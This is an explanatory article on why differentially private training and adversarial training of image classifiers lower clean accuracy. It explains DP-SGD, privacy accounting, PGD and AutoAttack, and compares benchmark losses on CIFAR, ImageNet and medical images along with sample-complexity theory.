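# Why differentially private training and adversarial training lower ordinary accuracy, and why the two losses differ

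## How private training and adversarial training change ordinary training

A neural network learns to classify images from labelled examples. The trained network can reveal information about individual examples, such as whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. Differentially private training limits what the network can reveal about any one example. The network can also misclassify an image after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. Adversarial training makes the network's output more stable when the pixels change slightly. Both methods change the procedure that sets the network's weights, and both usually lower its accuracy on ordinary images.

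The procedure they alter is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network has a vector of weights w and a loss ℓ(w; x, y), which is large when the network gives input x a low score for its correct label y. At each step SGD draws a batch of B examples at random. For each example i it computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a change of the weights raises that example's loss fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

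w ← w − η · (1/B) · Σ gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate. A gradient can have any length, so this update does not limit how far one unusual example can move the weights. The update also uses only the training inputs, so the loss can be low at a training image but high at an image with slightly different pixel values.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record, and train on each. The algorithm uses random numbers, so each dataset yields a spread of possible models. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

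P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger privacy. With δ = 0, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A positive δ allows rare exceptions to this limit. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, recommend a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because in the worst case an algorithm could expose each record with probability δ, or δn records on average. They also warn that some papers instead compare datasets in which one record replaces another, which makes the same ε a roughly twice as strong guarantee.

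The factor e^ε is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. Suppose an attacker starts from even odds that a certain record was in the training set. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, when δ = 0, the model can raise the attacker's probability to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). That is about 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A survey technique from 1965 provides privacy similar to ε = 1. The respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to pick an answer at random. The recorded answer is then true three times in four. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, puts its privacy budget, ε, at log 3, or about 1.1.

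On its own, a guarantee of ε = 8 protects hardly anybody, but the usual private training algorithm leaks much less than its ε would allow. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analysed a run at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the records that were not in the training data can correctly flag at most 61% of those that were. By the same conversion, the limit at ε = 1 is about 16%, while blind guessing achieves 10%. Someone who knew only ε and δ, and not the algorithm, would have to allow for more than 99.9% at ε = 8. Two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise giving ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than noise giving ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

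Ponomareva and colleagues describe privacy as strong when the privacy budget is at most 1 and reasonable when it is at most 10, though they concede that the threshold of 10 is a widely used goal that nobody had documented. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that everyone report results at budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 8.

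### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, takes its usual form from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It places each of the N training records in the batch independently, with probability q = B/N, and computes every example's gradient separately. Next it clips. A gradient longer than a chosen length C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.5 does not change. The algorithm sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by B and updates the weights:

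w ← w − η · (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC · ξ ], where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

The vector ξ consists of independent standard normal numbers. Private training must clip each example's gradient before summing them. Engineers often clip the averaged gradient to keep ordinary training stable, but that doesn't limit how much any single example contributes to the average.

After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise in the direction of that change has standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. To tell from the noisy sum whether the record was included, someone must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. Privacy therefore depends on σ and not on C, because the noise scales with the clipping length. But C strongly affects learning, because lowering it reduces the noise while distorting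 the average gradient more, as long gradients lose most of their length and short ones lose none.

### Why the budget limits the number of steps

Every training step uses the data again and reveals a little more about it. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε of all the steps, which would exhaust any reasonable privacy budget early in training. A privacy accountant is a program that computes a much tighter total from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q, the number of steps T and δ. With σ = 4, q = 1%, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the accountant built by Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier composition theorem. They also proved that noise of the order of q√(T · log(1/δ))/ε is enough, so at a fixed budget and sampling probability, four times as many steps need about twice the noise.

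Ordinary SGD has no privacy budget, so it can run until the loss stops falling. In private training, the engineer usually fixes the budget, ε and δ, first and then looks for a noise multiplier σ, sampling rate q and number of steps T that stay within it. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a dataset of a million examples, with batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1. One pass over the data gives ε = 0.59, and a hundred passes give ε = 4.62.

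The CIFAR-10 run that Gomez and colleagues analysed uses settings from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022): 2,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 9.4, and batches of about 16,384 out of 50,000 images. If a record is in the batch, the two bell curves for that step lie about 0.11 standard deviations apart. Over the whole run the equivalent separation is 1.57, which gives the 61% ceiling above. If every record had taken part in every step at the same noise level, the separation would have been √2000/9.4, or about 4.8. Random sampling reduces the separation because an observer cannot know which steps a given record influenced. A larger batch divides the noise by a larger B, but it also raises q, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

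Accountants have improved over time, so a published ε depends partly on the software. In the example of a million images, an older method gives an ε of 1.2 after the first pass instead of 0.59 for the same training run. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ask authors to name their accountant. The calculation also assumes independent sampling, but Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that practical code shuffles the data and splits it into batches. Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers every intermediate model as well as the final one, and no later processing of the weights can weaken it.

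### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training starts from a different worry and changes the objective itself. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker may add to each input x any change u whose size is at most r, and the trainer looks for the weights that do best against the most harmful change:

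minimize over w the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖u‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w; x + u, y) ]

Ordinary training minimizes the average of ℓ(w; x, y), which is the special case of adversarial training where the perturbation radius r is 0. Papers on robustness commonly write ε for the radius, but here ε always means the privacy budget, as it does in privacy papers.

The meaning of the radius depends on how the size of a change is measured. An ℓ∞ limit bounds the largest change to any single value in the image. With r = 8/255, every colour value of every pixel may change at once, each by up to 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can change one value by 0.5, or change every value by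 about 0.009, which is a little over 2 units out of 255. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. We therefore can't tell which attacker is stronger by comparing 8/255 with 0.5.

No practical method finds the exact maximum for a large network, but projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random point within the allowed distance r of x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed. For an ℓ∞ limit, it then moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It projects any value that is now more than r from the original back to the boundary, then repeats the process from the new point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 units within a radius of 8, so a value could move up to 14 units, almost the full width of the permitted interval.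 The trainer then makes an ordinary SGD update on the altered images with their original labels. With seven steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem justifies that last step by showing that the gradient at the worst input is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. Modern networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximately worst inputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply and the case for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds inputs with nearly as high a loss as any gradient-based search would find on those networks, though an isolated worse input could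 still exist.

### Testing robustness with AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a fixed limit, called the radius. A robust accuracy means little without its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They set the radius at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers choose such radii so that no permitted alteration changes an input's true label.

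Robust accuracy cannot feasibly be computed exactly for networks of useful size. Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound, because an image that withstands one attack may not withstand another, and a weak attack overstates a fragile model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published defence by a constant, PGD succeeded on images it had previously failed to break.

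Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. For 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. It is popular largely because it needs no tuning, which makes results from different groups comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. However, Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, and Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers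 and certain other designs from their leaderboard because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

### Two kinds of sensitivity and one measure of cost

DP-SGD computes gradients on the original images, then clips them and adds noise, while adversarial training alters the images and uses the resulting gradients as they are. With DP-SGD, the distribution of possible trained models hardly depends on whether any one record was in the data. Adversarial training instead concerns a single trained model, which should give the same answer at x and at x + u. Neither property implies the other by definition, so a private model may change its answer when a few pixels shift, and a robust model may reveal who was in its training set. The privacy budget is proven to hold against every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power, whereas a measured robust accuracy holds only against the attacks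 tried so far.

For both methods, the clean-accuracy loss is the clean accuracy of a matched baseline minus that of the private or adversarially trained model, in percentage points. A matched baseline has the same architecture and learns from the same data in the ordinary way. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of a shortfall comes from the safety method and how much from an older or smaller network. Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that robustness papers rarely report such a baseline. Bunzel looked for one for each of 186 adversarially trained models, found published accuracies for the exact architecture in only 90 cases, and used a related architecture for 94 more. These figures came from existing publications and model collections, so the training data and recipe may differ as well.

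Private training also complicates the match between a private network and its ordinary baseline. Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, rescales each example using the other examples in its batch. One record therefore influences the gradients of all the rest, and clipping each gradient no longer bounds that record's effect. De and colleagues replaced batch normalization in their CIFAR-10 networks with group normalization, which treats each image separately. A strict baseline for those networks must also use group normalization.

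## How much accuracy each method costs on image benchmarks

### Private training on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues trained private CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, meaning from random initial weights and with no other dataset, and most later work on private image classification compares its results with theirs. They used two Wide-ResNets, WRN-16-4 and WRN-40-4, which have 16 and 40 layers and are four times as wide as the basic design. The better of the two at each ε classified 56.8% of test images correctly at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. With ordinary training, WRN-16-4 exceeds 94% and WRN-40-4 exceeds 95%. The 40-layer network loses at least 38.6 percentage points at ε = 1, where it scores 56.4%, and at least 13.6 at ε = 8. These comparisons are inexact because the ordinary-training figures come from the original Wide-ResNet paper, whose networks use batch normalization,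 unlike the private ones.

The published ε covers only the final training run. De and colleagues tried many learning rates and noise levels on the same data and did not count the privacy loss from that search. A hospital that tuned a network on its own records would have to count the search against its privacy budget or accept worse settings.

The accuracy loss at a given ε also depends heavily on the training recipe. At ε = 8, a WRN-40-4 without normalization layers reached 50.8% on images held out for validation. Adding group normalization raised this to 66.3%, and increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 images raised it to 70.0%. The next large gain, from 71.2% to 78.4%, came from averaging each image's gradient over 16 randomly cropped or flipped copies before clipping. The averaging uses no extra privacy budget because the clipped average still has length at most C. With two smaller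 changes included, accuracy reached 79.7%, a gain of 29 points with the same network layout and privacy budget. The final network classified only 81.5% of its own training images correctly. Ordinary networks of this size fit nearly all of theirs, so most of the accuracy loss from private training already appears on the training data.

Accuracy at ε = 8 has hardly changed since. Klause and colleagues soon added their own normalization layer to this recipe and reached 82.5%, the highest from-scratch figure in Bao and Bindschaedler's 2025 survey, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*. Accuracy has improved more at ε = 1, where Tang and colleagues reached 72.3%. Their result is from scratch only in a loose sense, because they first trained the network on other images, though these were synthetic images generated by random processes rather than photographs.

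Small improvements in this literature deserve some suspicion. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 recent techniques and got results consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but only seven techniques kept their full advantage on other datasets or architectures. Private training adds its own randomness to every result, and some of the papers whose techniques fell short had reported only a single run. Separate groups can also get different results from the same algorithm. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, measured 71.0% accuracy for DP-SGD on a WRN-16-4 at ε = 8, while De and colleagues had reached 79.5% with the same architecture and privacy budget.

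Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Their network reaches 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8, compared with 92.4% without privacy. Their method replaces the network's output probabilities with a random draw from a distribution that depends on them, then computes the loss from these noisy probabilities. It does not clip the gradients. Its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's because it treats every label as public and protects only the images.

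The proof also seems to have a gap. Rao and colleagues argue that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, uses only the noisy probabilities, so it cannot reveal anything more about the images. But backpropagation also multiplies by the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and those depend on the original image and, in the first layer, contain its pixel values. Until someone closes this gap, these figures are not good evidence of how much private training lowers accuracy, and the table below leaves them out.

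### Private training on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MNIST

Private training from scratch does far worse on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In 2022 Kurakin and colleagues reached only 6.9% accuracy at a loose privacy budget of ε = 13.2. De and colleagues then reached 32.4% at ε = 8 with NF-ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 that needs no batch normalization. Both the standard ResNet-50 and NF-ResNet-50 reach about 76% with ordinary training, so private training lowered accuracy by about 44 points.

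Poor tuning explains part of that loss. ImageNet runs take so much computation that De and colleagues could try only a few settings, each with one random seed. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) describes a way to search with less computation. When the noise multiplier σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on the number of steps and on the ratio of the sampling rate to σ. Sander and colleagues therefore cut the batch from 16,384 images to 128 and reduced σ by the same factor, which leaves the averaged gradient about as noisy as before. These small runs provide no useful privacy, but the researchers could use them to choose settings. A private run with the chosen settings and a batch of 32,768 images then reached 39.2% at ε = 8. When they repeated De and colleagues' experiment, they got 30.2% instead of 32.4%, so a difference of a point or two between papers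 means little.

Later methods have reached similar accuracy. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% at ε = 8 with an optimizer that updates only the weights with the largest noisy gradients, and in November 2025 they still cited 39.2% as the best result. *DiSK* (2024) filters noise out of successive gradients and reaches 36.9% with a small vision transformer. Three optimizers on three architectures have all stayed below 40%, so an unlucky choice of network is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

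CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. *DiSK* reaches 41.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-16-4, compared with 40.6% for the previous best method at the same privacy budget. A WRN-28-10, a larger network of the same family, scores 80.75% when trained without differential privacy. The loss is therefore at most about 39 points, and would probably be somewhat smaller if both figures came from the same network.

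Private training loses little accuracy on easy datasets such as MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST, and *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 97.8% with private training at ε = 1 and 98.9% at ε = 8.

### Private training on medical images

Standard image benchmarks contain photographs of things like frogs and lorries, which rarely need privacy, so Mokhtari and colleagues propose two medical datasets instead. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, each graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, labelled for five conditions. If each image counts as one record, the privacy guarantee at ε covers only a single image, and a patient with several images has weaker protection overall.

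Mokhtari and colleagues measure AUC instead of accuracy. For a single condition, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so a ten-point loss in AUC is not equivalent to a ten-point loss in accuracy, and the two should not be averaged together.

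On CheXpert, a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch with differential privacy reached an AUC of 76.9% at ε = 1, 77.8% at ε = 3, 77.9% at ε = 5 and 78.7% at ε = 8. The same network reached 87.3% without privacy. On EyePACS, the private AUC rose from 55.5% at ε = 1 to 57.7% at ε = 8, compared with 62.0% without privacy. One group ran the private and ordinary versions with the same optimizer, so these baselines are better than those for CIFAR-10, though only the ordinary runs used early stopping.

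*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) covers five collections of chest X-rays and reports larger losses. On UKA-CXR, networks trained from random weights scored 51.8 at a privacy budget of at most 1 and 52.4 at a budget of at most 9, but 76.5 without privacy. On PadChest, the corresponding scores were 53.4, 56.5 and 73.7. On VinDr-CXR, the private network lost nothing, but only because ordinary training from random weights also failed, scoring 51.5, while an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet scored 88.5.

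### Adversarial training across 186 models

*VanillaBench* is the broadest set of measurements for adversarial training, in which Bunzel compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. The models fall into four tracks. On CIFAR-10, 98 were tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 20 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Another 38 were tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and 30 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet.

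Robust networks lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with baselines of the same or a related architecture. For only those architectures with their own published baseline, the average losses are 7.9 points (41 models), 4.0 (9 models), 14.0 (10 models) and 8.5 (30 models), respectively. Bunzel counts every ImageNet match as direct, but some of the robust networks have a modified first stage that the baseline lacks.

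The 17.5-point loss for CIFAR-100 looks like an overestimate. The most robust model on that track has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. WRN-40-8, the substitute for this architecture, scores exactly that on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best network in the comparison scores 96.08% and an ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 80.75%. The CIFAR-100 comparison apparently includes a CIFAR-10 figure. Measured against 80.75%, the model would lose 5.6 points instead of 20.2. The 14.0-point loss from direct matches should be free of this error, but it is based on only ten models.

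The most robust model in each of the four tracks uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already robust network. On CIFAR-10, the top ℓ∞ model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, and the top ℓ2 model has 95.5% and 87.3%. The corresponding figures are 75.1% and 44.8% on CIFAR-100, and 78.8% and 62.1% on ImageNet.

The means include many old models, so they overstate how much accuracy adversarial training loses at its best. The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to ℓ∞ attacks average 93.7% clean accuracy, only about two points below a typical matched baseline. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, but architectures also improved over that period. Some of the gain has little to do with adversarial training. For example, MixedNUTS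 comes within 0.11 points of its CIFAR-10 baseline by blending the outputs of a robust network with those of an ordinary one.

About a quarter of the CIFAR models under ℓ∞ were trained on additional data that their matched baselines did not have. This makes the loss look too small, because the extra data would raise an ordinary network's accuracy too. The leaderboard also contains no model later than 2024, so *VanillaBench* cannot show whether the loss has shrunk since then.

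### How the choice of baseline changes the loss

Comparing the same robust models with a different baseline can double the measured loss. Bunzel's mean losses against the best ordinary network of any kind are 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 7.7 under ℓ2, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. The ImageNet baseline in this comparison is CoCa, a large model with 91.0% accuracy that learned from huge collections of images and text outside ImageNet. Most of the extra nine points reflect CoCa's advantage over an ordinary ResNet or transformer, not an effect of robustness. Bunzel also provides baselines restricted to models without extra data, but the best ImageNet figure among them is still 91.0%, so the filter does not seem to work.

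Even when the robust and ordinary networks share an architecture, the measured loss depends on which ordinary accuracy is used as the baseline. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracies that the software library torchvision lists for its original training recipe. Using the library's weights from an improved recipe would make the loss larger. A mistake in the baseline can matter more than the choice of recipe. In earlier results, one robust ResNet-18 appeared to beat its ordinary counterpart by 21 points, until Bunzel corrected the ordinary network's accuracy to 93.02%.

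A weak baseline can make the loss from privacy look small. Tramèr and Boneh trained a private CIFAR-10 classifier on fixed, hand-designed image features, and De and colleagues list its accuracy as 60.3% at ε = 1 and 69.3% at ε = 3. At ε = 1 it beats the privately trained Wide-ResNets. But it reaches only 71% without privacy, so at ε = 3 it loses less than two points against its own baseline and about 26 against a WRN-40-4 trained without privacy. On CheXpert, Mokhtari and colleagues trained a small network on fixed features and obtained an AUC of 79.7% at ε = 8, against 80.7% without privacy. A hospital that chose this private model would lose one point against the same model without privacy, but 7.6 points against the non-private Wide-ResNet, which reaches 87.3%.

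Which comparison to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to deploy a private or robust model should compare it with the best ordinary model available. To measure what clipping, noise or altered inputs do to learning, a researcher should keep the architecture and data the same in both models. The theories in the following sections are about the effect of training, so they should be tested against the accuracy loss from this matched comparison, provided that the baseline is a reasonably good classifier.

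### When adversarial training costs nothing or helps

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when the training set is small. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained ordinary and robust networks on training sets of increasing size, drawn from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With few training images, the robust networks had higher clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this advantage shrank, and the robust networks eventually had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones.

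Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit as a form of data augmentation. Engineers routinely train on shifted or mirrored copies of an image so that the network learns to ignore changes that don't affect the label. An adversarial change doesn't affect the label either, and it is the change that currently increases the network's error most. When there are few training images, training on these changes can raise accuracy more than the constraint lowers it. The researchers suggest that the effect is weaker on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for recognizing objects than for reading digits.

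A training method called AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong network of the time, by 0.7 points on the full ImageNet dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained the network on ordinary and altered images together but gave each kind its own batch normalization layers. The two kinds have different statistics inside the network, so sharing these layers hurts accuracy on ordinary images. At test time the network uses only the normalization layers for ordinary images. AdvProp aims to improve clean accuracy, not to match the robust accuracy of the models on RobustBench.

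Language models can benefit in a similar way. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed slightly during training even though the word itself cannot. *FreeLB* (Zhu et al., 2020) applied adversarial changes to the embeddings while fine-tuning language models. The average score of BERT-base, a standard model for analysing text, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The altered embeddings don't correspond to actual text, so the method acts as a regularizer, a constraint that helps a model generalize, and doesn't directly protect against an attacker who rewrites a sentence.

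In *VanillaBench*, by contrast, the best results for robust models are 0.40 points above the baseline on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 0.39 points above it on ImageNet. Differences that small mean little when the baselines come from other people's training runs. None of the from-scratch private results above clearly beats its own baseline either.

### The two losses side by side

The table lists results for private training from scratch next to Bunzel's results for adversarial training. The accuracy losses in the last column are means over all matched models, with the mean over direct matches in brackets.

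| Dataset | Private result | Source of private result | Loss from privacy | Loss from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.4% at ε = 1; 81.4% at ε = 8 | De and colleagues | at least 38.6 points; at least 13.6 points | ℓ∞, 8/255: 7.6 (7.9) points; ℓ2, 0.5: 3.5 (4.0) points |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | *DiSK* | at most about 39 points, against a larger network | ℓ∞, 8/255: 17.5 (14.0) points |
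| ImageNet | 39.2% at ε = 8 | Sander and colleagues | about 37 points | ℓ∞, 4/255: 8.5 (8.5) points |
| CheXpert | AUC 76.9% at ε = 1; 78.7% at ε = 8 | Mokhtari and colleagues | 10.4 AUC points; 8.6 AUC points | no result |
| EyePACS | AUC 55.5% at ε = 1; 57.7% at ε = 8 | Mokhtari and colleagues | 6.5 AUC points; 4.3 AUC points | no result |

The privacy budget ε and the radius r have no common unit. The budget limits a ratio of probabilities under two possible training sets, while the radius limits a distance between two images. We therefore cannot say which radius is as demanding as ε = 8, and the fourfold difference in the ImageNet row does not show that privacy lowers accuracy four times as much as robustness does.

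Either loss can also take almost any value, depending on the privacy budget or the attack radius. At a budget close to 0, the noise hides nearly everything in the data, and accuracy falls to chance. The same happens if the radius is so large that the attacker can turn every image into uniform grey. A very small radius makes adversarial training nearly the same as ordinary training, and a very loose budget removes the need for noise. The losses in the table therefore depend on the budgets and radii that became conventional among researchers. If researchers had standardized on ε = 50 and 16/255, the losses from private training would be smaller and those from adversarial training larger.

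Results within a single column also come from different settings, so comparing them requires care. The ℓ∞ radius for the ImageNet models is half that for the CIFAR models, so the smaller loss on ImageNet does not show that adversarial training is easier there. In the private column, the results at ε = 8 use different values of δ and very different numbers of training images.

### Patterns that a theory has to explain

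Both losses are larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes with 5,000 each. The adversarial loss rises from 7.9 to 14.0 points in directly matched comparisons, and the private loss rises much more steeply. Adversarial training roughly triples the error rate on CIFAR-10, however, from about 4% to 12%, but raises it by a factor of only 1.6 on CIFAR-100, from about 22% to 36%. Anyone proposing a theory should therefore specify whether it predicts the drop in percentage points or the ratio of error rates. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, since private training loses only a point or two on MNIST, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10.

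Private training from scratch roughly halves accuracy on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks keep about nine-tenths of baseline accuracy on ImageNet. The units problem prevents us from ranking the two losses, but it does not explain why the private loss nearly triples between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the same ε. The number of images per class may matter more than the total, and ImageNet has only about 1,280 per class. Public pretraining removes most of the private loss, as a later section describes.

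Each time the privacy budget ε doubles between 1 and 8, the 40-layer network regains 7.6 to 9.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CheXpert, moving from ε = 1 to ε = 8 recovers less than two of the 10.4 AUC points that private training loses, and the other chest X-ray collections show the same plateau. If noise alone caused the loss, one would expect a looser budget to recover more of it.

Tsipras and colleagues found that when they used adversarial training on all the available images, clean accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation radius grew. Mixing unaltered images into each training batch did not prevent the fall. With small training sets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, so a theory of how it affects accuracy has to allow for gains as well as losses.

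## The view that both losses come from too little data

The two constraints can be compared by how many training examples they require, whereas ε and r share no common scale. On the simplest account, each constraint raises the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A dataset large enough for ordinary training can then be too small for private or adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy. With enough data, both losses would fade. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* that learning a linear classifier under both constraints can take more examples than under either alone.

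### How many examples privacy requires

Theorists usually measure a learner by its excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model's expected loss is than the best achievable in its class. For convex losses, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, proved that a close relative of DP-SGD achieves an excess risk of the order of

1/√n + √(p · ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

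for n examples and p parameters. The sampling term, 1/√n, has nothing to do with privacy. A training set is a random sample, and an average over n random examples typically misses the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

The privacy term comes from a limit on the number of useful training steps. After T steps, the error left by incomplete optimization is about 1/√T, so more steps help. But at a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the noise in each step must grow in proportion to T · ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²), with n² in the denominator because one record changes an average over n records by at most about 1/n. Each of the p parameters receives its own noise, so the total variance is p times as large. Further steps stop helping once this total exceeds the size of the gradient, which happens after roughly ε²n²/(p · ln(1/δ)) steps. Substituting that number for T in 1/√T gives the privacy term.

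No other private algorithm could do much better in the worst case. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, had already shown that every private algorithm leaves an excess loss of order √p/(εn) per example on some datasets, even when the loss is linear in the parameters. Their bound is on the training loss, so the shortfall appears even on the examples used for training, as it did in De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. With δ = 0, the bound rises to order p/(εn).

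Suppose the formula's constants are 1, the model has a million parameters, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1. At 10,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.01 and the privacy term is 0.37. The privacy term reaches 0.01 only at about 372,000 examples, or about 513,000 if δ is at most 1/n², as the theorem strictly requires. Doubling the data halves the privacy term but divides the sampling term by only 1.4. The two are equal at about 13.8 million examples, and beyond that privacy contributes the smaller share of the error. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) describes privacy as free once there are at least as many examples as parameters, because the order of the excess loss is then the same with and without it. With fewer examples than parameters, privacy provably increases the excess loss.

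These figures are in units of loss, so 0.01 does not mean one percentage point of accuracy. They also depend on the loss being convex, which means that along a straight line between any two settings of the weights, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at the ends. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so noisy steps still drift towards the bottom. Logistic regression on fixed image features has a convex loss, but a deep network does not. Swapping two of a deep network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, yet averaging the old and new weights usually gives a worse network, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Noise may push such a network into a poor region that it never leaves, and the theorem does not cover this.

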